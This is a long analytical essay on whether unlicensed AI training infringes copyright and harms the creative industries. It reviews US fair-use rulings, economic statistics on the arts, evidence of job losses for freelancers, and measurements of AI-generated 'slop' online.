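### One novel's path through the law

Suppose a novelist has published a detective story, and an AI company wants to train a chatbot on it.

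#### Bought and scanned

The company might buy a copy, cut off the binding and scan the pages. Anthropic did this in bulk, mostly with used books, and Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the scanning was fair use. Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) reprints the judge's explanation that Anthropic had only replaced its print copies with "more convenient space-saving and searchable digital copies", without adding to the number of copies or passing any on. The novelist earns no royalty when a second-hand copy is sold, so a company can obtain her book lawfully without paying her.

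#### Downloaded from a pirate library

Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent research library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, even though Anthropic later trained on some of the books and bought copies of others. He analysed the library and the training as separate uses, so the company could win on training and lose on the library. The table is based on *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of his decision.

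| Factor | Scans of bought books | Pirated library copies | Copies used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours fair use | Against | Favours fair use |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Against | Favours fair use |
| Effect on the market | Neutral | Against | Favours fair use |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

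The ruling does not quite settle whether a company may download a pirated novel, train on it at once and delete it. Alsup plainly thought this unlawful too, calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). But he added that he did not have to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept the books.

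Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria took a more lenient view. Meta had tried to license books from publishers, found it harder than expected and turned to pirate libraries. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Chhabria treated the downloading as part of the training and thought the piracy relevant to bad faith, but found that it did not "move the needle". Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reports that the authors suing Meta also lacked evidence that its use of the pirate libraries had significantly harmed their market. Chhabria's fair-use ruling covered Meta's own copying, but not the authors' claim that Meta had passed pieces of the books to other people while downloading them.

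The two judges sit in the same federal district, and neither has to follow the other's ruling. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement ended the piracy claims in *Bartz* before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning.

#### Used in training

Alsup called the training itself "quintessentially transformative" and Chhabria called it "highly transformative". Both judges accepted that the companies had reason to copy whole books, since models improve with more high-quality text. Both also rejected the claim that authors lose a licence fee. Chhabria reasoned that authors have no legal right to monopolise a market for such licences, even if one exists.

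They agreed on this for different reasons. Alsup relied partly on the analogy with human learning. Chhabria rejected that analogy and relied on the difference in purpose, since people read novels for entertainment and education while a language model can perform a wide range of tasks. His reasoning is safer for the companies because it doesn't depend on the analogy.

Alsup counted the second factor against Anthropic because it had chosen the authors' books "for their expressive qualities". The other three factors outweighed this one, but the finding supports the Copyright Office's view that training draws on the part of a book that copyright protects. It also fits poorly with the claim that training extracts only statistics.

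Rights holders think Alsup made serious mistakes. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues, among other things, that he misread *Warhol* and gave too little attention to the effect on the market.

#### Competing with machine-made novels

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether an AI model harms a novelist's market if it writes detective stories that fill online shops. Alsup refused to count this as harm, while Chhabria thought it might be the most important harm of all.

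Chhabria suggested that machine-made books might not affect the sales of famous writers but might "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*. He predicted that plaintiffs "will often win" if they bring better evidence of market effects. Meta had argued that the fourth fair-use factor does not cover harm from dilution. Chhabria answered, "But that can't be right", which the Authors Guild quotes with approval.

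The authors still lost, because their complaint did not mention dilution and they produced almost no evidence of it. The Mass Law Blog notes that they relied mainly on press reports about AI novels flooding Amazon, while Meta produced data showing that the model's release had not affected their sales. Later plaintiffs would have to show that the particular model can and will write full-length books in the same genre, that these books reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the plaintiffs' books.

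*Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) points out that Chhabria's remarks on dilution were also dicta. He did not need them to decide the case, so other judges can ignore them. A Lawfare critique warns courts against presuming harm from dilution, because new media have often enlarged the market for older works and even made them more valuable.

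Causation is a harder problem for the theory. If the company had left out this one detective story, the model would write just as many competing stories. The novelist can reply that courts applying the fourth factor also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, and a model trained on no unlicensed fiction might write much worse detective stories. But that model could still learn from books that are out of copyright or that publishers have licensed. So she would have to show that training on the unlicensed books increased the competition her book faces, and neither California case produced evidence about that.

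#### Reproduced in an answer

Finally, a user might ask the chatbot for the novel's first chapter and get it almost word for word. Neither California judge had to rule on this. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* never alleged that Claude had given users infringing text, and Anthropic used software to prevent that. Alsup wrote that they would have "a different case" if Claude had. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria found that Meta's Llama model could produce small snippets of the plaintiffs' books but, as Legal Newsline puts it, "can't spit out enough to matter".

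The company would struggle to defend the reproduced chapter as fair use, since the reader gets the novelist's own words and can enjoy them as a buyer would. The chapter would also weaken the company's defence of the training, because both judges relied on the absence of such outputs.

This is more likely with some books and models than others. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, whose research Sag cites, found that one large version of Llama had memorised few books to any great extent, but could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. A famous detective story that people quote widely online is probably at greater risk than an obscure one.

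Courts in other cases have begun to consider the output of AI models. In October 2025 Sidney Stein, the judge in the OpenAI litigation, refused to dismiss a claim over ChatGPT's detailed summaries of novels, including *A Game of Thrones*. He thought a jury could find the summaries similar enough to the novels to infringe, and left fair use for later. The following month a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics, both by storing them in its models and by reproducing them in answers. German law has no general fair use defence, so the decision is of limited help in predicting how American judges will rule.

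### The search tool that lost

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* is among the first AI training cases to reach a federal appeals court. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database lawyers use to look up court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each decision. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival that would answer a lawyer's question with relevant passages from the decisions, which nobody owns.

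ROSS hired another company to write roughly 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and several passages from court decisions, marked according to how well they answered it. The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. The passage they marked as the best answer was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that the copying of 2,243 headnotes was beyond reasonable dispute.

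ROSS never showed the headnotes to its customers, so the case was a good test of the argument that copying is fair if the author's expression stays inside the company. ROSS lost in the Third Circuit on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose" and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. It had run advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms had switched. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training was an intermediate step but focused on the resulting product, and concluded that the use was "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports.

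Her opinion affirmed a February 2025 ruling by Judge Stephanos Bibas, who had gone further than the California judges on licensing. He held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" to count as harm (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025). It did not matter to him whether Thomson Reuters had itself used the headnotes for training, though Montgomery-Reeves noted that it had.

She also said that ROSS's product "was not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages and created no new expression. AI companies will rely on this distinction, which helps them. A general chatbot does many things that no novel does, so it is harder to argue that they share a purpose. But a company that trains a song generator on songs and sells it to people who would otherwise buy music looks rather like ROSS, and the new expression in its output makes it compete more directly with musicians.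 The *New York Times* can make a similar argument about a chatbot that answers questions about the news.

Commentators disagree about how widely the reasoning applies. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) concludes that the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters* should worry generative AI defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of fair use and of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected parties to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Judges in California and New York may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

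### The case against OpenAI

The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Stein in Manhattan. His court has handled a dozen combined cases since April 2025, including suits by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked him for summary judgment, which would decide fair use and related claims without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. Stein does not appear to have ruled by early December.

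Rijo reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. The usual statutory minimum for infringement is $750 a work, so if all of them qualified, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe at least $8.1 billion.

Many groups in the artists' campaign are also taking part in the case. The RIAA, the National Music Publishers' Association and SAG-AFTRA filed briefs for the plaintiffs. Cate Blanchett joined a brief that officially favours no outcome, though Hendrix observes that its argument that licences for AI training are workable helps the plaintiffs. Public Knowledge and the Foundation for American Innovation, where the campaign's critics Garcia and Hogg work, are on the other side.

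Both sides have advertised their support. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, counted 52 briefs in the first week and reported that most backed the plaintiffs. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings in favour of fair use, among them the US government's statement of interest, and mentioned none from the other side. The 20 include Sag's brief, although it formally supports neither party. Stein can learn little about the law from the number of briefs, since any organisation with a stake in the outcome can ask to file one.

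#### Sag against the Copyright Alliance

Sag and the Copyright Alliance disagree about what makes a use transformative. Sag would judge a model by what it produces under realistic conditions. If ordinary users do not receive the authors' expression, he sees no reason to care about "vague assertions" that the model has absorbed its value. The Copyright Alliance sees no transformative purpose in training, but its stronger argument is that such a purpose would not be enough to make training fair use. The Copyright Office and Chhabria also thought that a transformative use could fail to qualify as fair use because of its effect on the market. The Google Books decision supports Sag's position and binds Stein, who must either follow it or explain why a chatbot is different.

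Sag argues that copyright owners cannot control the market for transformative uses, and that licensing deals made to gain access or avoid litigation do not prove that a wider market exists. The Copyright Alliance argues that the number of deals proves it does. The strength of its argument depends partly on how transformative training is. If training is highly transformative, a court would not expect the user to pay, so the *Texaco* reasoning has little force. If it is only slightly transformative, the existing deals become good evidence of a loss.

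They disagree less about the other kinds of harm. Sag calls dilution a speculative and collective harm, which he thinks fits poorly with the rights of individual authors. But he allows that "indirect expressive substitution", in which outputs replace a work without copying it, may count in suitable circumstances. He also thinks a company's failure to get lawful access to a work may matter under the fourth factor, though he rejects Alsup's treatment of the acquisition as a separate use. The Copyright Alliance's complaint about pirated sources could therefore still matter under Sag's view.

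#### Wikimedia's middle position

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither party. According to Rijo, it agrees that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely was not. This distinction fits the existing cases better than either side's full position. Training copies stay inside the company, as most of Google's scans did. A fetched page goes to someone who might otherwise have visited the site, and the fourth factor has always covered that kind of substitution. The distinction helps the novelist less, because her main worry may be competition from new books that don't copy hers.

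### How far the law supports each side

The signers accuse the companies of building AI "without authorization or regard for copyright law". The charge of disregard best fits Anthropic's decision to keep a permanent library of pirated books, where Alsup found that every fair-use factor weighed against the company. Meta's turn to pirate libraries after its licensing talks also looks like disregard, though Chhabria excused it. But the charge is wrong about training in general. When the artists signed in January 2026, both American rulings on training a language model had favored the companies.

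The companies' slogan that training is fair use is also too broad. It is well supported when the developer of a general text model bought the books and prevents the model from repeating them, and the authors cannot prove lost sales. The defence is weaker if any of those conditions is missing. Chhabria expected many future plaintiffs to win on market harm, and the Third Circuit has rejected the idea that training is automatically fair because the copies stay out of sight. Companies that make music and image generators have particular reason to be cautious about relying on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, because their products serve much the same purposes as the works they copy.

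## Are the creative industries a national asset that AI training endangers?

The signers begin by saying that America's creative community is "the envy of the world" and creates jobs, growth and exports. Official figures support these economic claims, although the largest totals in circulation count far more than artists' work. It is harder to show that unlicensed training endangers these industries, because most of the harm researchers have measured comes from competition with AI products, which would continue even if AI companies paid for every work they used.

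### How large the creative industries are

The best official figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product (GDP). Its *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2023* (2025) put arts and culture at $1.17 trillion in 2023, or 4.2 percent of GDP, with 5.4 million jobs. After inflation, the sector grew by 6.6 percent that year, compared with 2.9 percent for the whole economy. The claim about exports also holds up. The National Endowment for the Arts' *The U.S. Arts Economy in 2023* (2025) reports a trade surplus of $36.8 billion, with exports of $91.3 billion and imports of $54.5 billion.

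A satellite account brings together national statistics on a subject that is spread across the usual industry categories. BEA's statisticians estimate how much of each industry's output is arts and culture, and count only that share. According to *ACPSA Industry Key 2023*, they counted 98.2 percent of the output of independent artists, writers and performers, 31.5 percent of publishing and 3.7 percent of retail.

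Even so, the account covers many people who have little in common with the signers. Governments employ 1.6 million of the 5.4 million workers, for example in school art classes and public libraries. Independent artists, writers and performers contributed $43.9 billion, less than 4 percent of the total. The job count includes only wage and salary workers, so it misses self-employed illustrators and novelists, who may have the most to fear from AI.

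Copyright lobbyists usually cite a larger figure. Dutra and Stoner (2025), in *Copyright Industries in the U.S. Economy*, put the "core copyright industries" at $2.1 trillion in 2023. These are industries whose main purpose is to create, produce, distribute or exhibit copyrighted material. The total rises to $3.37 trillion with the addition of makers and sellers of televisions and computers, and part of the output of industries such as furniture, transport and telecommunications. The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), whose members include the RIAA and the Motion Picture Association, commissioned the report, which relies mostly on government data and follows a World Intellectual Property Organization classification.

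| | BEA arts and culture account | IIPA core copyright industries |
|---|---|---|
| Value added, 2023 | $1.17 trillion | $2.10 trillion |
| Share of GDP | 4.2% | 7.66% |
| Jobs | 5.4 million employees | 11.6 million, including proprietors and seasonal workers |
| Sales abroad | $91.3 billion of exports | $272.6 billion of exports and foreign sales in selected sectors |
| Software | Arts-related software only | All software |

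Software probably explains much of the gap. Software publishing alone contributed $380 billion to GDP in 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Latest USPTO Study on IP-Intensive Industries Shows Increasing GDP and Job Levels* (2026). That is almost a fifth of IIPA's core total for 2023. Dutra and Stoner also include software in their foreign sales figures but don't report it separately, so readers can't subtract it.

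This means that IIPA's totals can include AI companies. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that firms producing AI models now account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's output. These firms were much smaller in 2023, so they cannot have added much to IIPA's current figures. But if illustrators lose work to an image generator and its maker's revenue grows, a future edition could show growth in the "copyright industries" while illustrators earn less.

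The pay figures give a misleading picture of artists' lives. Dutra and Stoner report average compensation of $141,880 in the core industries, 50 percent above the national average, but well-paid software engineers pull that average up. The Authors Guild surveyed more than 5,000 American authors, the people in whose name the campaign speaks, and found that the median full-time author earned about $20,000 from writing and related work in 2022.

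An industry's size also does not show how much of it depends on copyright. Miller and Kolev (2026), in *Intellectual property and the U.S. economy in 2024*, a report for the US Patent and Trademark Office, concede that they "cannot isolate" the effect of intellectual property from other influences. The office counts 7.1 million jobs in copyright-intensive industries, while IIPA counts 11.6 million, so the count depends heavily on the definition used.

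The government may never publish newer official figures for the arts. In *Prepared Testimony to the Appropriations Subcommittee*, Breaux (2026), who heads the association of state arts agencies, told Congress that BEA had announced in February 2026 that it would stop producing the arts account regularly. Breaux asked for the account to be restored. In June, BEA (2026) promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy, so the government may soon have a measure of what AI adds to GDP but no current one for the arts.

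### "The envy of the world" and soft power

Surveys give some support to the boast that America's creative industries are "the envy of the world." Pew Research Center's *Young people are more likely to embrace American entertainment* (2021) found that across 16 other countries, a median of 71 percent of people rated American entertainment, including films, music and television, as the best or above average. American technology scored 72 percent, so AI companies could make a similar claim.

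China also has a large copyright sector. *Copyright industry exerts influence on China's economy* (Cao, 2025) reports an official estimate of $1.38 trillion for 2024, or 7.46 percent of Chinese GDP. The nearest American equivalent is IIPA's broad total of 12.3 percent. If the two countries define the sector similarly, the American one is larger both in dollars and as a share of the economy, though both totals include software.

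The coalition's launch release also appeals to "soft power", a term the political scientist Joseph Nye coined around 1990. The coalition's warning is right only if American culture gives the United States influence abroad and unlicensed training weakens that culture.

Two days before the campaign began, the consultancy Brand Finance (2026) published its annual soft power ranking. The United States came first with 74.9 points out of 100, but its score had dropped by 4.6 points, the steepest fall among 193 countries. China was less than 1.5 points behind. Brand Finance links the American decline to a backlash against "America First" policies, and still ranks the country first for arts and entertainment. Admiration for American culture did not stop the country's reputation from falling when its policies became unpopular, though the fall might have been worse without that admiration.

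South Korea is a more encouraging example for the coalition. Its government spends more than $400 million a year promoting Korean culture through one agency alone. Modern Diplomacy's *Is Soft Power the New Hard Power?* (2026) argues that the country's cultural appeal helped to offset the damage from its recent constitutional crisis. That is plausible, but the argument rests on the same ranking. Place Brand Observer's *The US in Decline as Hard Power Returns* explains that Brand Finance surveys more than 150,000 people about their perceptions of other countries. A good score does not show that anyone abroad acted differently because they liked a Korean film or song.

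The second half of the argument, that AI training endangers these industries, has even less support. American arts and entertainment still ranked first more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The coalition offers no evidence that the damage has begun, though it could come later.

### An old appeal that other countries can reverse

Copyright owners were making this economic argument long before generative AI. In 1982 Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, asked Congress to act against the home video recorder. He stressed the trade surplus that American films earned and warned that Japanese recorders put it at risk. He also said the recorder was to film producers what the Boston Strangler was to a woman home alone. Within a few years, home video was one of the studios' largest sources of income.

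IIPA has commissioned its economic reports since 1990, and in the preface to the latest one its staff call such studies "a compelling argument for improved laws". An earlier edition valued the core industries at $1.2 trillion. Next TV's *Study: Copyright Industry Worth $1.2 Trillion* quotes a member of Congress who used it to praise strong intellectual property rights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Our Beliefs about Intellectual Property* goes further and ties such rights to national security. The present warning could still be true, since AI competes with creators in a way the video recorder did not, but the large numbers would look much the same whether or not AI was doing harm.

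The patriotism also depends on where the campaigners live. In November 2026 Australian creative and media groups were running a campaign called "Not AI's to Take". Its website, *Protect Australian Creativity*, says that "Foreign AI shouldn't use our creative work without permission and payment". The organisers value their sector at A$70.3 billion a year and count almost 600,000 workers. Peter Garrett, the Midnight Oil singer and former government minister, calls what is under consideration "theft, plain and simple", which is nearly the American signers' wording. He is objecting to a possible change in the law, so he would presumably still consider the copying theft if Parliament allowed it.

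The coalition can present licensing in Washington as a way to protect both the American creative industries and American AI. Australian campaigners have no comparable AI industry to protect, and the companies they accuse are mostly American. An Australian novelist has the same complaint as an American one if a company trains on their books without asking. But the national interest is less clear for Congress, because a general duty to license would also send American money to rights holders in Australia and elsewhere.

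### What has happened to creators' work

The coalition's claim that the copying "imperils U.S. jobs" conflates unpaid licence fees with the loss of customers to AI products. Researchers have learned much more about the loss of customers than about the unpaid fees.

Some of the best evidence comes from freelancing websites, where clients advertise small jobs. In a 2025 paper in *Management Science*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied nearly 1.4 million job posts from one large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared posts for work that AI could easily do with posts for work that relied more on manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent relative to the comparison group. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared.

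These effects are large, but they come from job advertisements on one website, and some of the lost work was programming. The remaining jobs in the exposed fields were more complex and paid better. In a 2024 paper in *Organization Science*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed individual freelancers on Upwork and found smaller losses. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed occupations such as writing got about 2 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5 percent less a month, and a good record did not protect them from these losses.

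Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the overall labour market so far as small and mixed, with some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. This is compatible with serious harm to illustrators or copywriters, who make up a tiny part of the workforce.

Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain for a 2025 report, and 39 percent said generative AI had already reduced their income. Eighty-five percent expected their income to fall in future, but that figure reflects worry more than actual losses. Both figures may be too high if worried novelists were more likely to respond, and a novelist whose sales drop cannot easily tell whether AI is the reason.

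Official statistics show that the value added by independent artists, writers and performers fell by 11.9 percent after inflation in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. AI may not explain the fall, because Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike for much of that year, and the National Endowment for the Arts notes that the fall only returned value added to about its 2019 level. Between 2019 and 2023, employment fell by 13 percent in film and by 9.5 percent in sound recording, even though the value added by both industries rose. This pattern began before generative AI was widely available.

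The most alarming numbers are forecasts that right holders paid for. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, commissioned one from the consultancy PMP Strategy in 2024. PMP estimated that by 2028 AI would put at risk 24 percent of music creators' revenue and 21 percent of film and television creators' revenue. These figures depend on guesses about how quickly audiences and clients will accept AI work. CISAC blames the losses on both unpaid training and competition from AI output, the same two causes that the launch release combines.

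### Would the losses remain under licensed training?

If a company had licensed every picture it used to train an image generator, the artists would have received a fee. But the company would own the same model and could sell the same pictures. A client who stopped hiring illustrators because the generator was quick and cheap would still have stopped. The freelancing studies give no evidence that the 17 percent fall in image jobs depended on whether the training was licensed.

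Illustrators' protection from low prices could depend partly on how AI companies pay for training. A single fee would do little, because it would not raise the cost of producing one more picture. A royalty on each picture would raise that cost, though it might have to be high to persuade a client to hire a human illustrator, who can cost hundreds of times as much as AI.

A right to refuse could matter more, because the company might then not get the same training data. In a 2025 experiment, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers with graduate training and several AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. They had 159 readers compare the passages without knowing which were human. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a model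 further on an author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, the experts preferred the AI passages for both style and quality.

The plaintiffs in the California cases lacked this kind of evidence. It suggests that training on a particular novelist's books can produce a stronger competitor to her, so her refusal would have some value. But the experiment tested short passages rather than whole novels, and measured readers' preferences rather than sales. Refusing would also give her little protection from a general model trained on thousands of other writers. An ordinary commercial illustrator would gain even less by refusing, because no client needs a picture in that illustrator's style in particular, and only a mass refusal would weaken the image generator.

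Licence fees would also fail to reach many of the people who lose work, because the fees go to whoever owns the works in the training data. An illustrator who starts a career in 2027 faces the same competition as everyone else but has no old pictures to license. If beginners suffer most, as the Federal Reserve economists' findings tentatively suggest, paying for past work is a poor remedy.

The complaint about free riding may still justify payment, but it does not support the launch release's suggestion that licensing would keep the creative industries safe.

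### Will creators stop making new work?

The coalition's prediction of a world without human art relies on the traditional economic case for copyright, which is that people produce more creative work when they can earn money from it.

Some historical evidence supports that case. Michela Giorcelli and Petra Moser examined about 2,600 operas that premiered in Italy between 1770 and 1900. Napoleon's conquests had brought copyright law to some Italian states decades before others, which let the researchers compare them. States that adopted basic copyright then produced more operas, and more of them were popular and lasting. Extending copyright long after the composer's death had no such effect.

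The history of recorded music offers less support for the coalition's argument. After the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half over about 15 years, after inflation. The coalition's reasoning implies that new music should have collapsed. In 2012 the economist Joel Waldfogel examined critics' rankings, radio play and sales, and reported no evidence that the quality of new music had declined since Napster. He attributed this to recording and distribution becoming much cheaper over the same period. AI may also lower costs for human artists, but unlike Napster, which only distributed songs that people had made, a song generator supplies an alternative to them.

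A closer comparison comes from a 2025 study by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam of an online stock-image market that began accepting AI-generated pictures. The number of images on sale rose steeply and buyers bought more, but the AI pictures crowded out human sellers and their work. Stock photographs are easy to replace because buyers rarely care who took them, whereas many readers and concertgoers do care who made what they are paying for.

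People wrote poems and songs before copyright existed, and most authors today carry on for little money, so a world with no human art is very unlikely. The risk is greater for work that is expensive to make and easy to replace, such as routine illustration or local news reporting, where a publisher that loses its income has to lay off staff. Artists have often supported themselves with small commissions for such work while they learn. If those jobs disappear, people will probably still make art, but fewer of them will be able to do it for a living.

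## Does unlicensed training cause misinformation, deepfakes and AI slop?

In the launch release, which Allegro reprints, the coalition says unlicensed copying feeds misinformation, deepfakes and "a vapid artificial avalanche of low-quality materials", but doesn't explain how. For copying to have these effects, a developer would have to train a capable generator on the copied work, someone would have to use the generator to make something false or worthless, and a website or app would have to show people the result. Licensing would prevent the harm only if it stopped one of those steps.

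Unlicensed training contributed to misinformation, deepfakes and AI slop in the sense that developers built today's generators largely from work they had not licensed, and without that work the generators would probably have arrived later or been worse. But this gives the coalition little support, because it also presents licensing as a way to build "the highest quality consumer and enterprise digital products". A licensed song generator of that quality could also fill a streaming service with songs nobody asked for.

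### How much slop there is

Researchers who study text usually run web pages through a detector, software that estimates from word choice and sentence patterns whether a language model wrote them. Detectors don't measure quality, so they would flag a careful article that a scientist drafted with ChatGPT as readily as a page of made-up gardening advice. Most of the figures below therefore cover all AI-generated material, not only slop.

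*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers newly published articles. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sample the whole public web, including old pages. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for entire websites that are mostly machine-written. The music streaming service Deezer publishes its own counts, most recently in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing's staff watched the videos the app showed them and sorted them by hand.

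| Source | What they counted | AI share | Published or seen | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% | Published | Three detectors, each with under 2% false alarms and, on average, under 2% misses |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | 10%, or about 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | Published | About 1% false alarms on older pages |
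| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% | Published | Estimate corrected for false alarms and misses |
| He and Govindan | Websites archived in 2026 | 20.9% | Published | 0.12% false alarms, but misses most text from the newest models |
| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing results for how-to searches, 2025 | 13.6% | Offered to searchers | As above |
| Wendel | Tracks delivered to Deezer, 2026 | Over 50% on peak days | Published | Deezer's announcement gives no error rate |
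| Wendel | Streams on Deezer | 1–3% | Heard, or played by bots | As above |
| Kapwing | First 500 TikTok videos shown to a new account, May 2026 | 59% | Seen | One account, sorted by hand |

Pew Research Center's figure for web pages was 10 percent and Visokay and colleagues' was 24 percent, a surprising gap because both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English, left out very short pages and adjusted for each detector's mistakes, which probably explains most of the difference. Both teams, like Graphite and He and Govindan, drew pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Pew notes that sites with paywalls are probably underrepresented there. If those sites rely more on human writers, all four analyses overstate the AI share of the web.

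The newest models cause an error in the other direction. He and Govindan generated test websites with several models released in 2026, and their open-source detector missed every site made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector did much better on a sample of recent AI-written pages, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000.

People see less AI text than these totals suggest. In an earlier Graphite study, only 14 percent of top-ranking Google results were AI-generated pages, according to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages at the best-connected sites, such as Harvard's and the Internet Archive's, and on 27.5 percent at the least connected, such as those of hair salons and roofing contractors. Bing seems to filter less than Google. A study by He and Govindan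 found that Bing ranked machine-written sites almost as high as others, and 44 percent of the study's searches returned at least one such site in the first ten results.

On Deezer, the difference between uploads and listening is very large, but listeners may not notice the AI music they do have. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that 74 percent of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's internal data show that 57 percent of people have some. Deezer has a commercial interest in the problem because it licenses its detection software to other companies, but its counts leave out songs made partly with AI, which its chief executive says are harder to detect (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*, 2026).

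Video may be where people see the most slop, though the evidence is thin. Kapwing's staff tried to count slop itself. They classed 104 of the first 500 short videos on YouTube as slop and found nearly three times as much on TikTok. But they used new accounts with no viewing history, so the experiment can't show what established users see. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* also notes that the sorting was subjective and that Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, has a commercial interest in human-made content.

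### Why people make slop

Most slop exists because it costs almost nothing to make and someone will pay for the attention it gets. A study by He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind about 80 percent of machine-written sites, compared with 60 percent of other sites. The largest cluster they found under one advertising account had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covers a narrow keyword, such as eggs, and attributes every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Graphite estimates that a human-written article costs hundreds of dollars, so a page with a few dozen readers would have lost money if a person had been paid to write it.

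Some operators don't need readers to make money. Another 32 sites in the study carried no advertisements but linked to websites that pay for such links to improve their search ranking. Many other machine-written sites belong to plumbers or clinics that wanted some text next to the appointment form, and these pose little threat to public information.

Fraud seems to be the main motive for AI slop in music. WIPO explains that streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for real artists. A fraudster uploads thousands of AI tracks and has bots play each one a modest number of times, because a single song with millions of plays would attract attention. Federal prosecutors described this method in 2024 when they charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up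 fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks on Deezer were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 percent of streams across its catalogue. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that the central risk is how abundance changes incentives, rather than abundance itself.

On video apps, AI slop gets many of its views from recommendation systems, whereas in music it gets many of its plays from bots. TikTok chooses videos for each user by predicting what will hold their attention, so a producer can reach a large audience without building a following. The ten highest-earning slop channels on YouTube make an estimated $33.6 million a year, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, and many producers live in countries where such income far exceeds local wages. Viewers have limited means of rejecting videos they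 don't want. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button works but is hard to find, and that unwanted topics often came back after an account stopped using it.

None of these incentives depends on whether the developer paid for its training data. Adobe says it trained its Firefly image generator on licensed stock pictures and works whose copyright had expired, though Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 percent of the training images were AI-generated, some with Midjourney. By April 2025, Adobe's customers had used Firefly to make more than 22 billion images and other files. Nobody has counted how many of them were slop, but licensed training did not keep the volume of output down.

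Deezer tries to reduce the reward for uploading AI tracks by leaving them out of its recommendations and paying no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. Both measures work equally well against tracks from licensed generators.

### Misinformation and missing journalism

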